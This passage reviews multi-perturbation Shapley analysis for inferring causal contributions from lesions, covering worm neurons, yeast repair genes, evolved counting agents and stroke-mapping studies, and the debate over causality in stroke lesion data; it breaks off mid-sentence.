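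The interaction between ASE and ASH was negative for every attractant except chlorine. A negative interaction is usually labelled redundancy, which is an odd description here because the ASE pair of neurons helps the worm approach and the ASH pair hinders it. Kaufman and colleagues read the result as mutual suppression, since ASE contributes less when ASH is intact than when it is gone. They predicted that ASE would work against avoidance in situations that strongly activate ASH.

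The predictor supplied 225 of the 256 scores for each attractant, and in the leave-one-out test it explained between 65% and 80% of the variance. The finding that ASE is important is reliable enough, since the original experimenters reached the same conclusion without the predictor. The finer comparisons are less certain. For example, Kaufman and colleagues report that the worm processes chlorine quite differently from biotin and cyclic AMP, although Bargmann and Horvitz had thought the three similar. Kaufman and colleagues may be right, but errors in the predicted scores could also produce such a difference.

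The yeast data were more complete. The elements were five genes that help a cell copy its DNA past damage from ultraviolet light, and a lesion was a gene knockout. The score was the share of colonies that survived the light, relative to normal yeast. Martin Kupiec's laboratory had tested 21 of the 32 possible combinations, and the predictor explained 79.6% of the variance. The two most important genes were *RAD18*, which is needed to modify a ring-shaped protein that holds the copying machinery onto the DNA, and *REV3*, which encodes an alternative copying enzyme. The other three, *RAD24*, *ELG1* and *CTF18*, encode parts of complexes that may load such rings onto the DNA. Their contributions differed markedly, and *CTF18* contributed only 4%.

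Kaufman and colleagues also wanted to know which combinations of genes contributed to performance. They rewrote the value function as a sum over groups of elements, in which each group's term is what the group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. Game theorists call these terms dividends. In the A, B, C system, the pair A and C has a dividend of 100, as does the pair B and C. The full trio has a dividend of −100 because the two routes overlap and the system cannot score 200. Every other group has a dividend of zero.

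The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. A gets half of 100 and loses a third of 100, which again gives 50 − 33.3 = 16.7. C gets half of each pair's dividend and loses a third of 100, which gives 50 + 50 − 33.3 = 66.7.

With five genes there are 32 dividends, too many to interpret. After dropping the small ones, Kaufman and colleagues arrived at

survival ≈ RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

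where each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it is knocked out. Every term contains *RAD18*, so in this approximation nothing survives without it. Splitting the terms equally gives *RAD18* 42.5% of the total, *REV3* 24.7%, *RAD24* 18.5% and *ELG1* 14.3%. *CTF18* drops out because its small contribution was scattered over many minor terms.

The formula led to two hypotheses that the contributions alone would not have. *RAD24* and *ELG1* still help when *REV3* is missing, so they probably also work with another copying enzyme, and Kaufman and colleagues proposed the one encoded by *RAD30*. *REV3* and *RAD18* alone still provide 26% of normal survival when all three loading genes are knocked out, so either the cell has other loaders or the *REV3* enzyme can do part of its job without any.

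Such analyses do not extend easily to a whole genome. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* points out that the number of double knockouts alone grows roughly with the square of the number of genes, and proposes MSA to summarise very incomplete data. Each gene would be described by its contribution to each of many tasks instead of by a single functional label.

### Evolved agents that count

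In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, the group returned to evolved agents and introduced variants of MSA for networks too large for a full table of scores. They applied the variants to four evolved networks that controlled foraging agents, the largest with 100 elements. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues reported that the variants accurately identified the contributing elements.

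Saggie-Wexler and colleagues made the foraging task harder. Their agents lived in the same walled grid of food and poison, but to eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for exactly K time steps and close its mouth on the last one, so it had to count the steps. They evolved two kinds of ten-neuron networks, one in which a neuron's firing depended only on its current input and another with "spiky" neurons, which could accumulate voltage over several steps and fire when it passed a threshold, as biological neurons do.

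They lesioned a neuron by making it fire at random at its usual average rate, rather than by silencing it. The rest of the network still receives the normal amount of activity, so the contribution measures what the neuron's pattern of firing adds, without the side effects of an unusually quiet neuron.

With ten neurons, they could score all 1,024 patterns for each agent and compute exact values. They then measured how distributed the processing was, using 1 minus the localisation index. Processing became more distributed as K rose from 1 to 6, and at a given K the spiky networks were more localised than the others. More distributed processing went with lower average evolutionary success, with correlations of −0.8 for the spiky networks and −0.9 for the others. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues conclude that longer counts require more complex networks, which are harder to evolve. However, each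 correlation uses only six waiting periods, and both quantities change steadily with K, so we would expect a high correlation whatever the reason.

The most detailed result concerns one spiky agent that counted to seven. It had 100 connections, so the researchers used estimated MSA, lesioning connections only while the agent stood on food. They scored the agent by the share of its arrivals at food that ended in a meal. They kept the connections whose estimated contributions differed significantly from zero at the 1% level, at which about one in a hundred useless connections would pass by chance. The remaining connections formed a small circuit of four neurons.

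Recordings of the neurons' activity then showed how the circuit counted. Food excited neuron 4, which excited neuron 7. Neuron 7 built up voltage during steps 3 to 5 and fired on step 6. This shut off neuron 4 on step 7, which closed the mouth. MSA had found the right four neurons among ten, but the values alone would not have revealed this sequence.

The researchers also used a lesion that removed only a neuron's ability to accumulate voltage, and applied MSA to combinations of these lesions to measure how much each neuron's accumulation contributed to the agent's success. In the agent that counted to seven, accumulation in neuron 7 contributed the most, although it changed that neuron's firing in only about 3% of the time steps of the agent's life. In other neurons, accumulation changed firing far more often but contributed little. Among the successful spiky agents that counted to four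 or more, an average of 5.35 neurons each supplied at least a tenth of the total contribution, but only 2.16 did when the lesion removed accumulation alone.

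## Stroke patients as lesion experiments, 2009 to 2025

A stroke kills brain tissue wherever a blocked or burst vessel cuts off the blood supply, often in several regions at once. Kaufman, Serfaty and colleagues (2009), in *Multiperturbation analysis of distributed neural networks*, tested whether MSA could use this damage in place of deliberate lesions. They studied spatial neglect, which the cooling experiments had also produced in cats. Their 23 patients, who had all had a first stroke in the right hemisphere, tried to mark the midpoint of a line. People who neglect the left side tend to put the mark too far to the right.

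The regions that contributed most to accurate marking were two gyri of the inferior parietal lobule, the superior parietal lobule, the front part of the junction between the temporal and parietal lobes, and the thalamus. Strokes seldom reach the superior parietal lobule, so conventional methods easily miss it. However, 11 regions have 2,048 possible lesion patterns, and the 23 patients could supply scores for only about 1% of them, so a predictor estimated the rest.

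### Turning scans into a game

Later clinical studies follow broadly the same procedure:

1. A trained reader outlines the dead tissue on each patient's scan, and software aligns the scan with a standard brain atlas.
2. The investigators choose the regions that will serve as elements and calculate what percentage of each one the stroke destroyed. They often add one more element, the "rest of the brain", for everything they left out.
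3. They convert each patient's clinical score into a measure of performance, because many clinical scales count deficits.
4. They either set a threshold above which a region counts as lesioned or keep the percentages as they are.
5. As in the animal studies, they train a predictor, check it by leaving out one patient at a time, and compute Shapley values from its predictions.
6. They repeat the analysis on bootstrap samples. Each sample is a random draw of patients, with replacement, that is as large as the original group, so some patients appear twice and others not at all. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty.

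The fourth step is new. The Shapley formula treats each element as either intact or gone, which was true in the yeast and worm experiments, but a stroke may destroy 15% of a region.

Zavaglia and colleagues compared ways of handling this in 148 patients scanned within 12 hours of a stroke. They had first analysed these patients in *Mapping causal functional contributions derived from the clinical assessment of brain damage* (2015). They used eight regions in each hemisphere, and the score was the patient's total on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), which ranged from 0 to 21 in this group.

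A single threshold for all regions works badly because strokes rarely destroy much of a whole lobe but can destroy most of a small structure deep in the brain. With a threshold of 50%, the patients with left-sided damage show only 4 distinct lesion patterns and those with right-sided damage only 6. Zavaglia and colleagues therefore gave each region its own threshold, the median damage among patients who had any damage there. This produced 37 distinct patterns for the left hemisphere and 40 for the right, out of 256 possible patterns for each.

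Their predictor was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns boundaries between categories. Trained on the thresholded data, the version with straight boundaries (a linear kernel) came within 3 points of the true score for 54% of patients with left-sided damage and 53% of those with right-sided damage. With shuffled scores, the figures were 36% and 34%. Training on the graded percentages gave slightly smaller errors, but the predictions for the 256 patterns bunched at a few values, which the researchers took as a sign of bias. They recommended the linear kernel with median thresholds for a data set of this size, but leaned towards graded training for small data sets because thresholding discards information.

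With the recommended settings, the caudate nucleus, the left insula, and the frontal and parietal lobes contributed most to performance. The right putamen and the left thalamus had negative values. How much should one trust this ranking? Zavaglia and colleagues also report how well the rankings from different settings agree, measured by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation:

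| Settings compared | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Graded or thresholded training, straight boundaries | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Graded or thresholded training, curved boundaries | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Straight or curved boundaries, thresholded training | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Straight or curved boundaries, graded training | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| All 256 patterns or 100 random orderings | 0.98 | 0.95 |

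Sampling orderings hardly changes the result (last row), which supports the use of estimated MSA. The first row casts doubt on the ranking, because two defensible ways of preparing the same data give unrelated orders of importance with the recommended kernel, even though their prediction errors are similar. Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that no predictor or threshold is best in general and advise investigators to test how sensitive their results are to these choices.

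### Neglect in grey and white matter

In *Game Theoretical Mapping of Causal Interactions Underlying Visuo-Spatial Attention* (2017), Monica Toba and colleagues returned to neglect with 25 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. They chose five regions of grey matter that brain imaging and magnetic stimulation had linked to attention in healthy people. Of these, the intraparietal sulcus, the temporoparietal junction and the inferior frontal gyrus contributed significantly. The regions interacted synergistically, which suggested that the fibres connecting them also mattered.

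The group then analysed the fibres in the same patients. In *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues (2020) used 11 tracts and the rest of the brain as elements. They had started with six tracts and added five after preliminary analyses showed that others contributed too. Each patient was scored on up to three tests. One was the line test. In the other two, the patient searched a cluttered page for all the bells or all the letter As, and the investigators compared the number found on the left and right. They used clinical cut-offs to classify each result as normal or pathological.

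Two tracts contributed positively to all three tests: the optic radiations, which carry visual signals from the thalamus to the visual cortex, and the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which links the frontal and occipital lobes. The front part of the cingulum, a bundle near the midline, contributed negatively to all three. For other tracts, the sign of the contribution depended on the test. The back part of the cingulum helped with the line test but hindered both searches. The corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, helped in the search for bells but hindered the search for letters.

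It seems odd that a tract would help a patient find bells but prevent the same patient from finding letters. One explanation is that the tests measure different abilities. Malherbe, Umarova and colleagues (2018) give this some support in *Neural correlates of visuospatial bias in patients with left hemisphere stroke*, where they found that the bells and line tests also depend on different structures after left-hemisphere strokes. The other explanation is that the data are too limited. The predictor was right for 91% of patients on the line test, 75% on bells and 68% on letters, compared with about 50% to 55% when the scores were shuffled. Only 19 patients took the letter test, and the predictor was right for 13 of them. Toba and colleagues also chose the kernel for each test that gave the highest accuracy on these same patients, so the figures are higher than they would be for new patients.

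The "rest of the brain" was among the strongest contributors to the letter test. Toba and colleagues had included this element as a check and said beforehand that a high value would mean they had overlooked important tracts, so by their own standard the list of 11 was incomplete for that test. The finding about the optic radiations also has a simpler possible explanation than attention. Six of the 25 patients were blind in the left half of the visual field, which damage to these fibres can cause, and someone who cannot see the left side of a page may miss the targets there without having neglect.

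### From hundreds of regions to a few motor pathways

Movement is a better test than attention because its anatomy is well known. The main route, the corticospinal tract, starts in the motor and sensory cortex, passes through the internal capsule (a dense band of fibres deep in each hemisphere), and runs down the front of the brainstem to the spinal cord. Each hemisphere mostly controls the opposite side of the body.

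Malherbe, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Game-theoretical mapping of fundamental brain functions based on lesion deficits*, analysed 394 patients soon after a stroke, using an atlas with 294 regions of grey and white matter. They first narrowed down the regions with voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, the standard univariate method of lesion inference, which tests each small cube of the scan separately. They then ran MSA repeatedly, discarding the region that contributed least each time, until a small set remained.

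For movement on the left side of the body, the set consisted of parts of the right putamen and internal capsule, the fibres just above the capsule, the paracentral lobule, and part of the cingulate gyrus. The set for the right side included the corresponding putamen and internal capsule in the left hemisphere, but its other members differed.

Because the candidate regions came from conventional mapping, the analysis could not identify any region that the mapping had missed. Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) skipped this preselection in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*. They studied 272 patients six months after a stroke and started with 150 regions and tracts plus the rest of the brain. The score recorded whether the patient had any weakness in the left arm or leg.

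Their predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In each round they sampled 1,000 orderings for each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, which required about 150 million predicted scores. They then grouped the weakest regions with the rest of the brain and repeated the analysis until they had the smallest set of regions for which the rest of the brain no longer contributed significantly.

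Three elements remained, all in the right hemisphere: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract, and a tract connecting the cortex to the cerebellum through the pons. None had a negative value. A neurologist would expect the first two, which is reassuring. The third is less certain, and Toba and colleagues acknowledge that it may appear only because strokes tend to damage it together with the others.

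The primary motor cortex was missing from the results, although it is important for moving the arm. Toba and colleagues suggest several reasons. Patients may have recovered from damage to the cortex within six months, and the NIHSS does not test the fine finger movements that such damage impairs for longer. Only 10 of the 272 patients had lesions in the motor cortex and the fibres just below it, so the data provided little evidence for or against its contribution.

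The random forest classified 95% of patients correctly, compared with 80% when the researchers shuffled the scores. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only 30 patients had weakness on the left, and predicting that no patient had it would have been right 89% of the time. The random forest still did better, with about 14 mistakes instead of 30. But all the information about which regions matter for left-sided movement comes from those 30 patients and how they differ from the rest.

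These two studies may make motor function look more concentrated in a few structures than it is, because their procedure searches for the smallest sufficient set of regions. If ten regions each made a small contribution, the iterations could discard them one by one, and the rest of the brain might still not reach significance because it pools them with much irrelevant tissue.

### A method for weak predictors

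In *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues (2023) objected that each research group using the method clinically prepared its data and tested significance in its own way, and that nobody had validated the method on simulated deficits, where the right answer is known.

The study included 107 patients, 58 with damage to the left hemisphere and 49 to the right, all tested one to three months after a first stroke. The score was the Fugl-Meyer Assessment of the arm opposite the lesion, which gives up to 66 points for arm and hand movements. The original atlas had 90 regions, too many for so few patients, so the researchers merged neighbouring regions until 26 were left. They divided the damage in each region by the worst damage any patient had there, so a "complete" lesion of a region means the worst in the sample.

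Their predictor keeps the damage graded. To score a lesion pattern, it compares the pattern with every patient, using the squared distance

d = Σ (intactness in the pattern − intactness in the patient)²

where the sum runs over the regions and intactness goes from 0 to 1. Each patient then gets a weight of e^(−15d). A patient who matches the pattern exactly has a weight of 1. If one region is half damaged in the patient but intact in the pattern, d is 0.25 and the weight falls to 0.02. With a mismatch of one whole region it is below one in a million, so the closest patients dominate. The researchers also added two imaginary patients, one with no damage and full marks and one with total damage and a score of zero.

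The prediction is the weighted average of the patients' scores, adjusted for the total amount of damage. Suppose the pattern leaves 21 regions intact, and the patients' weighted averages are a score of 60 and the equivalent of 24 intact regions. The prediction is then 60 × 21/24, or 52.5.

In the leave-one-out test, this predictor explained 7.2% of the variance among patients with left-sided damage and 13.1% among those with right-sided damage. Both figures beat chance, but they are low compared with the 2005 study, where the predictor for the worm data explained at least 65%. Much of the rest of the paper examines what can still be concluded when predictions are this weak.

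### The potentials formula

Ofir-Geva and colleagues introduced a new way to calculate Shapley values, adapted from work by the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. For K regions and a healthy score of M, the Shapley value of region i is

γ(i) = M/K + R(i) − mean(R)

with

R(i) = a₁(i)/1 + a₂(i)/2 + … + aₖ₋₁(i)/(K − 1)

Here a₁(i) is the average score of all patterns in which i is intact and one region is lesioned, a₂(i) is the same average when two are lesioned, and so on up to K − 1. The last term of γ(i), mean(R), is the average of R over all regions.

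In the A, B, C system, lesioning one element other than A gives 100 if it is B and 0 if it is C, so a₁(A) is 50. With only A intact the score is 0, so a₂(A) is 0. The full calculation is:

| Element | a₁ | a₂ | R = a₁ + a₂/2 | M/K + R − mean(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 + 50 − 66.7 = 16.7 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 + 50 − 66.7 = 16.7 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 + 100 − 66.7 = 66.7 |

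These values match those from averaging over the six orders of repair. The formula works even though R(i) uses only patterns in which i is intact, while a marginal contribution compares i intact with i lesioned. At each level of damage, the scores with i lesioned sum to the total of all scores minus those with i intact, and that total is the same for every region. The missing half of the comparison therefore adds the same constant to every region's value, and the terms M/K and mean(R) fix that constant by making the values sum to M.

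The advantage of the formula is that it sorts the evidence by depth of damage, so an investigator can stop early. With a cut-off at J lesioned regions, R(i) becomes

a₁(i)/1 + a₂(i)/2 + … + a_J(i)/J − a_J(i)/K

This amounts to assuming that a region contributes nothing when it joins a system with more than J lesioned regions. With 26 regions and a cut-off of five, the predictor scores 83,682 patterns instead of 67 million.

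Saving computing time was one reason for stopping. Another was that the average scores shrink towards zero as damage deepens, while the errors in predicting them stay about the same size, so beyond some depth each new term adds more noise than information. Few patients have such extensive damage, and those who do may be impaired in a different way from the others. Ofir-Geva and colleagues also preferred a fixed set of patterns to random orderings because it gives the same answer on every run.

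The cut-off can hide the contributions of redundant elements. In the A, B, C system, a cut-off of one gives 22.2 each for A and B and 55.6 for C. A system in which only C matters would get the same numbers, because single lesions cannot tell a redundant element from a useless one. A cut-off of five has the same limitation for any function that fails only when six or more regions are gone.

### Shrunken values and how to stretch them

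A weak predictor also pulls all the Shapley values towards their average, M/K. If a predictor used only the total amount of damage, regardless of location, every region would get exactly M/K, which is 3.85 when 100 points are divided among 26 regions. A slightly better predictor gives values that differ slightly from 3.85. Ofir-Geva and colleagues conclude that the order of the values is informative but their size is much less so.

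A region that does nothing will tend to get a small positive value, so a value above zero in the earlier studies is weak evidence that the region matters. Ofir-Geva and colleagues therefore tested whether a region's value exceeded the average. They also warn that when a predictor supplied the scores, a negative value does not prove that a region hinders performance. Shrinkage alone would not give a useless region a negative value, but prediction errors could, and they may explain the negative values for the putamen, thalamus and cingulum.

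To recover the true sizes, the researchers stretch the values away from the average by a common factor. They assume that most regions contribute nothing to a given task, so most values should cluster at zero. If the average is 3.85 and the cluster sits at 3.0, moving the cluster to zero takes a factor of 3.85/(3.85 − 3.0), or about 4.5. A region with a raw value of 6 then moves to about 13.6. This calibration needs a clear cluster below the average, and Ofir-Geva and colleagues say it fails when a function is highly distributed. Calibrated values aren't evidence that a function is localised, because the calibration assumes that it is.

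They tested the method on simulated scores, using the patients' real lesions. For each simulation, they picked three of the 26 regions at random and set each patient's score to the sum of those regions' intactness. They did this for 120 sets of regions in each hemisphere group. A cut-off of five worked best overall. With a correction for testing many regions, the method detected 75% of the critical regions in the right-hemisphere group and correctly classified about 90% of the others as non-critical. The figures for the left-hemisphere group were 73% and 85%.

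Those rates still produced many false discoveries, because 23 of the 26 regions were irrelevant in each simulation. In the right-hemisphere group, the method flagged on average 2.2 of the three critical regions and 2.4 irrelevant ones, so about half of its discoveries were false. In the left-hemisphere group, false discoveries outnumbered true ones by roughly three to two. The simulated scores were also easy to analyze, because they contained no noise and each region's contribution was simply added, without the redundancy or synergy that MSA is designed to handle. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) later ran simulations on a larger set of 581 patients in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*.

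### Two hemispheres, two answers

On the real scores, the results differed between the two hemispheres. After damage on the right, four regions stood out: the ventral brainstem (calibrated value 29), the primary somatosensory cortex (22), the primary motor cortex (21) and the basal ganglia (13). Together they account for 85 of the 100 points. After damage on the left, the supplementary motor area, the superior frontal gyrus and the paracentral lobule stood out, but each had a value of only about 7.

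Three of the four right-hemisphere regions carry out movement, while the first two on the left help to plan it. The paracentral lobule normally controls the leg, and the researchers suggest that it may take over some control of the arm after a stroke. But the same artery supplies the paracentral lobule and the supplementary motor area, so strokes tend to damage both, and one of the two may be a false positive. (Shared blood supply is also central to the objection that stroke data cannot show causes at all.)

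An earlier univariate study of mostly the same patients had produced a very different list. Of the regions it identified after right-sided damage, only the basal ganglia reappeared. Ofir-Geva and colleagues attribute this to MSA's ability to detect regions that strokes seldom damage, since the earlier study excluded tissue damaged in too few patients. That may well be right, but the values of such regions also depend on few patients. In the bootstrap, the values for several regions, including the motor cortex, somatosensory cortex and basal ganglia on the right, formed two separate humps, one high and one near the values of unimportant regions, so whether the motor cortex appeared important depended on which patients were in the sample.

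When the humps were far enough apart, the researchers calculated the standard error from only the hump that contained the original estimate. They argue that using both would be too conservative. But using both would reflect the uncertainty better, because the second hump is evidence that a different sample could have led to a different conclusion.

They also compared how concentrated the function was in each hemisphere by applying the localisation index from the early agent studies to the uncalibrated values. The index was 0.13 for the right hemisphere and 0.09 for the left. They interpret the difference as a sign that the left hemisphere, which is dominant in most people, has more spare capacity, so its regions can stand in for one another after a stroke. In the simulations the index was the same for both groups, which suggests that the difference does not come from the lesion patterns.

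The difference could also arise because the predictor was weaker for the left hemisphere. A weaker predictor shrinks the values more, which lowers the index whatever the brain is like. The simulations do not rule this out, because they replaced the real scores with scores that were equally predictable in both groups. The t value of 59 is also inflated, because Ofir-Geva and colleagues treated 1,000 bootstrap samples as 1,000 independent observations. The spread across bootstrap samples is already the standard error, so the difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The left hemisphere may well be more redundant, but these data are only modest evidence for it.

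### How the choice of regions shapes the answer

Three studies have now applied MSA to the movement of the left side of the body after damage to the right hemisphere, and no two lists are the same:

| Study | Time after stroke | Score | Elements at the start | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malherbe and colleagues | Acute stage | Motor part of the NIHSS | 294 | Internal capsule, putamen, fibres above the capsule, paracentral lobule, cingulate gyrus |
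| Ofir-Geva and colleagues | 1 to 3 months | Fugl-Meyer score for the arm | 26 | Ventral brainstem, somatosensory cortex, motor cortex, basal ganglia |
| Toba and colleagues | 6 months | Any weakness of arm or leg | 151 | Internal capsule, corticospinal tract, tract to the cerebellum |

These findings disagree less than they appear to. The motor and somatosensory cortex, the fibres above the capsule, the internal capsule and the ventral brainstem all lie along the corticospinal tract, and the putamen is part of the basal ganglia. A cut anywhere along a pathway can stop the signal, so every region along it is essential. Which region the analysis credits depends on the atlas's boundaries and on which parts the strokes in the sample happened to damage.

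Boundaries matter even with perfect data. Suppose that C in the A, B, C system is a fibre tract and that another atlas divides it into an upper and a lower half, both of which have to be intact. A third atlas keeps C whole but merges A and B into one region:

| Atlas | Shapley values | Total for the tract | Localisation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.50 |
| A, B and two halves of C | 8.3, 8.3, 41.7 and 41.7 | 83.3 | 0.38 |
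| A and B merged, and C | 50 and 50 | 50 | 0 |

The tract's share ranges from 50 to 83.3, and the function can look fully distributed or fairly localised, even though the system has not changed. Each set of values is correct for its own game. A localisation index therefore means little on its own, and two indices can be meaningfully compared only when the regions are the same, as they were for the two hemispheres in the study by Ofir-Geva and colleagues.

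The number of patients limits how finely the brain can be divided. Zavaglia and colleagues put the limit for full predicted MSA at around ten regions, given the usual size of stroke studies. Regions this coarse can contain tissue with quite different functions. The atlas region for the motor cortex includes the areas for the face, hand and leg, and strokes mostly damage the lower part, which has little to do with the arm. A patient can therefore have a heavily damaged "motor cortex" and a working hand, which may be why the region did not stand out in the left-hemisphere group.

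Investigators also divide the brain more finely where they already expect to find an effect. Ofir-Geva and colleagues kept regions with a known role in arm movement separate and pooled many others into the rest of the brain. This is sensible with 107 patients, but a small area with an unexpected role would have had little chance of showing up, because the tissue pooled with it would dilute its effect.

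## The dispute over whether stroke data can show causes, 2014 to 2024

Researchers can choose which regions of a cat's brain to silence by cooling, but a stroke destroys the tissue supplied by the blocked artery, so regions that share an artery tend to be damaged together. A region that plays no part in an ability may therefore be destroyed in nearly every patient who has lost that ability.

Suppose that an ability depends on a region with two halves, A1 and A2, and that damage to either half abolishes it. Region B plays no part in the ability, but it lies upstream on the same artery, so every stroke that reaches A1 or A2 also destroys B. A hospital has 40 patients:

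| Patients | A1 | A2 | B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | lesioned | intact | lesioned | lost |
| 10 | intact | lesioned | lesioned | lost |
| 20 | intact | intact | intact | normal |

Univariate lesion inference tests each region separately. B is perfectly associated with the deficit, because everyone with damage to B has lost the ability and everyone else has kept it. A1 has a weaker association, because 10 of the 30 patients whose A1 is intact have also lost the ability, and the same is true of A2. The map therefore wrongly peaks at B, and adding more patients of the same three kinds would only make this result more statistically significant.

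### How far univariate maps shift

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, explained the bias with a similar example and then measured it in the scans of 581 people with acute strokes. Because nobody knows for certain where real functions are located, they simulated deficits by picking one voxel (a small cube of the scan, here 2 mm wide) and labelling a patient as impaired if the lesion covered it. They then ran the standard test at every voxel and measured how far the centre of the resulting map was from the voxel they had picked.

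They did this for all 90,469 voxels where at least four patients had lesions. The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors consistently ran along the arteries, from the cortex towards the deep white matter and from the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes towards the middle cerebral artery.

Reducing a large cluster of voxels to its centre explains little of the error. Mah and colleagues tested this with a more realistic model, in which the critical tissue was a whole Brodmann area (a region of cortex defined by its cell structure) and damage to at least a fifth of it caused a deficit in 90% of cases. The average error was 15.9 mm measured from the centre of the map and 15.2 mm measured from its most significant voxel.

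They also simulated a deficit caused by damage to either Brodmann area 39 or Brodmann area 44, both of which researchers have linked to neglect. The univariate map centred instead on the superior temporal gyrus, which an earlier lesion study had named as the seat of neglect. The simulation shows how damage to two other regions could have produced the earlier study's result, though it doesn't prove that study wrong.

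*Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* reports very similar errors in people with language disorders after a stroke. The errors were smaller when the simulated functions followed arterial territories instead of Brodmann areas, as one would expect if the arteries cause the errors.

Multivariate lesion inference models the damage to all regions together. When Mah and colleagues trained a support vector machine on all the voxels at once, the voxels with the largest weights lay in the two correct areas. They concluded that mapping functions from strokes requires such a method, but warned that it would need hundreds to thousands of patients and might fail with more than two critical areas. They also noted that if an irrelevant variable tracks the deficit better than any true pattern of damage, no method can recover the right answer from the data.

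### Patterns that no patient has

The 40 patients come close to that last case. Treat A1 and A2 as a single region A, as a coarser atlas would, and every patient has either both A and B intact or both lesioned. To compute Shapley values, an investigator also needs the score with only A intact and the score with only B intact. No patient supplies either, so they depend on the predictor:

| What the predictor assumes | Score with only A intact | Score with only B intact | Value of A | Value of B | Interaction |
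|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | +100 |
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | −100 |

All four predictors fit every patient perfectly. Leaving out one patient at a time doesn't help choose between them, because the patient left out always has one of the two patterns already in the data used to fit the predictor. Real lesion data have a milder form of this problem whenever few patients have damage to one region without the other.

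Nachev (2014) argued in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that dividing the brain into large regions hides the error inside them, so that no multivariate method can address it. MSA is open to this objection because investigators have too few patients to use many small regions.

Christoph Sperber discussed causality in a 2020 article, and Sperber and Umarova set out the argument in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology* (2024). They agree that multivariate methods are better at representing regions that interact, but dispute that these methods also cope with regions that strokes damage together. Stroke scans are observational data, and their variables are so strongly correlated that a few dozen recurring patterns account for almost all the damage across more than 900,000 voxels.

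A statistician who found such correlations among the variables of an ordinary regression would not infer causes from its coefficients, even if one model included all the variables. Sperber and Umarova say the same of machine learning, which finds associations. If damage to one of several highly correlated regions causes a deficit, damage to any of them will predict it.

*Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping* uses causal inference to answer an earlier form of this argument. It concludes that suitable multivariate methods can remove the bias if only one region affects the score and no further clinical data are available, and supports this with simulations on a public set of lesions. There is good reason to expect this result, because lesions cause deficits and not the other way round, so the main concern is bias from damage to other regions. An investigator who has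 measured that damage can compare patients who differ in one region but match in the others.

Such a comparison requires particular kinds of patients. In the example, patients with damage to B alone who had kept the ability would rule out the second and third rows of the table, and patients with damage to A alone who had lost it would rule out the fourth. Without these patients, a method designed for causal inference would do no better than MSA unless it also used knowledge from outside the data, such as the anatomy of the pathways. Sperber and Umarova are therefore right that using a multivariate method does not guarantee correct causal conclusions, but finding patients with more informative lesions may help more than changing the algorithm.

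Unmeasured causes are another difficulty. Age or general health can affect a patient's score, and a scan that shows dead tissue may miss regions that survive but no longer work. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality* recommends distinguishing between sites where damage causes the symptom, sites where damage is incidental, and these spared but dysfunctional sites.

### Inhibition or artefact

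Claims that one region inhibits another are especially sensitive to missing patterns. In *Revisiting 'brain modes' in a new computational era* (2020), Toba, Godefroy and colleagues re-examined a 1998 scheme that describes four elementary relations between regions and deficits. In the simplest, a single region is responsible for the deficit. Sperber and Hans-Otto Karnath responded with a letter, asking in its title whether inhibition between human brain areas might be a methodological artefact. Their example was a simulation using 131 lesion maps supplied with a lesion-mapping software package (Sperber, 2019, *Data for Sperber & Karnath*). Toba and colleagues published a reply, which Zavaglia and colleagues later cited in support of combining the best available method with data as free of noise as possible.

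Such an artefact is easy to construct. Everyone in a sample of stroke patients has damage somewhere, so those with damage in a harmless place have usually escaped damage in a critical one. Suppose 40 patients have damage only to a critical tract T, which the investigators left out of their atlas, and 60 have damage only to region B, which contributes nothing to the ability being tested. Everyone with B intact is then impaired, while everyone with B lesioned performs normally. The analysis therefore gives B a value of −100, as though it suppressed the ability.

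Adding T to the atlas and some healthy people to the sample makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. The investigators now know that performance is 0 when only T is lesioned, and 100 when only B is lesioned or neither is. They still don't know the score when both are lesioned. If it is 0, T gets a Shapley value of 100 and B gets 0. If it is 100, T gets 50 and B gets −50, and B is an inhibitor like the colliculus in the idealised version of Sprague's cats.

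Sprague could infer inhibition because his experiment included the second lesion. To infer inhibition from stroke data, researchers likewise need patients with damage to both regions who do better than patients with damage to only one. Toba and colleagues inferred negative contributions for white matter tracts, but they had 25 patients and 11 tracts, so few patients could have provided that comparison for any given pair of tracts.

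### Four methods on 581 patients

Zavaglia and colleagues tested how well MSA performs when the right answer is known. They used the same 581 patients as Mah and colleagues, and Nachev co-authored both studies. They divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas, chose one or two as the source of an imaginary function, and calculated each patient's score from the damage there. They ran 41 single-region models and 50 two-region models.

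In the binary models, a region counted as lesioned if its damage exceeded the median threshold that the group had recommended in 2016, and the score was either normal or pathological. In the graded models, the score depended on how much of the region was intact. The researchers then gave the lesions and scores to four methods:

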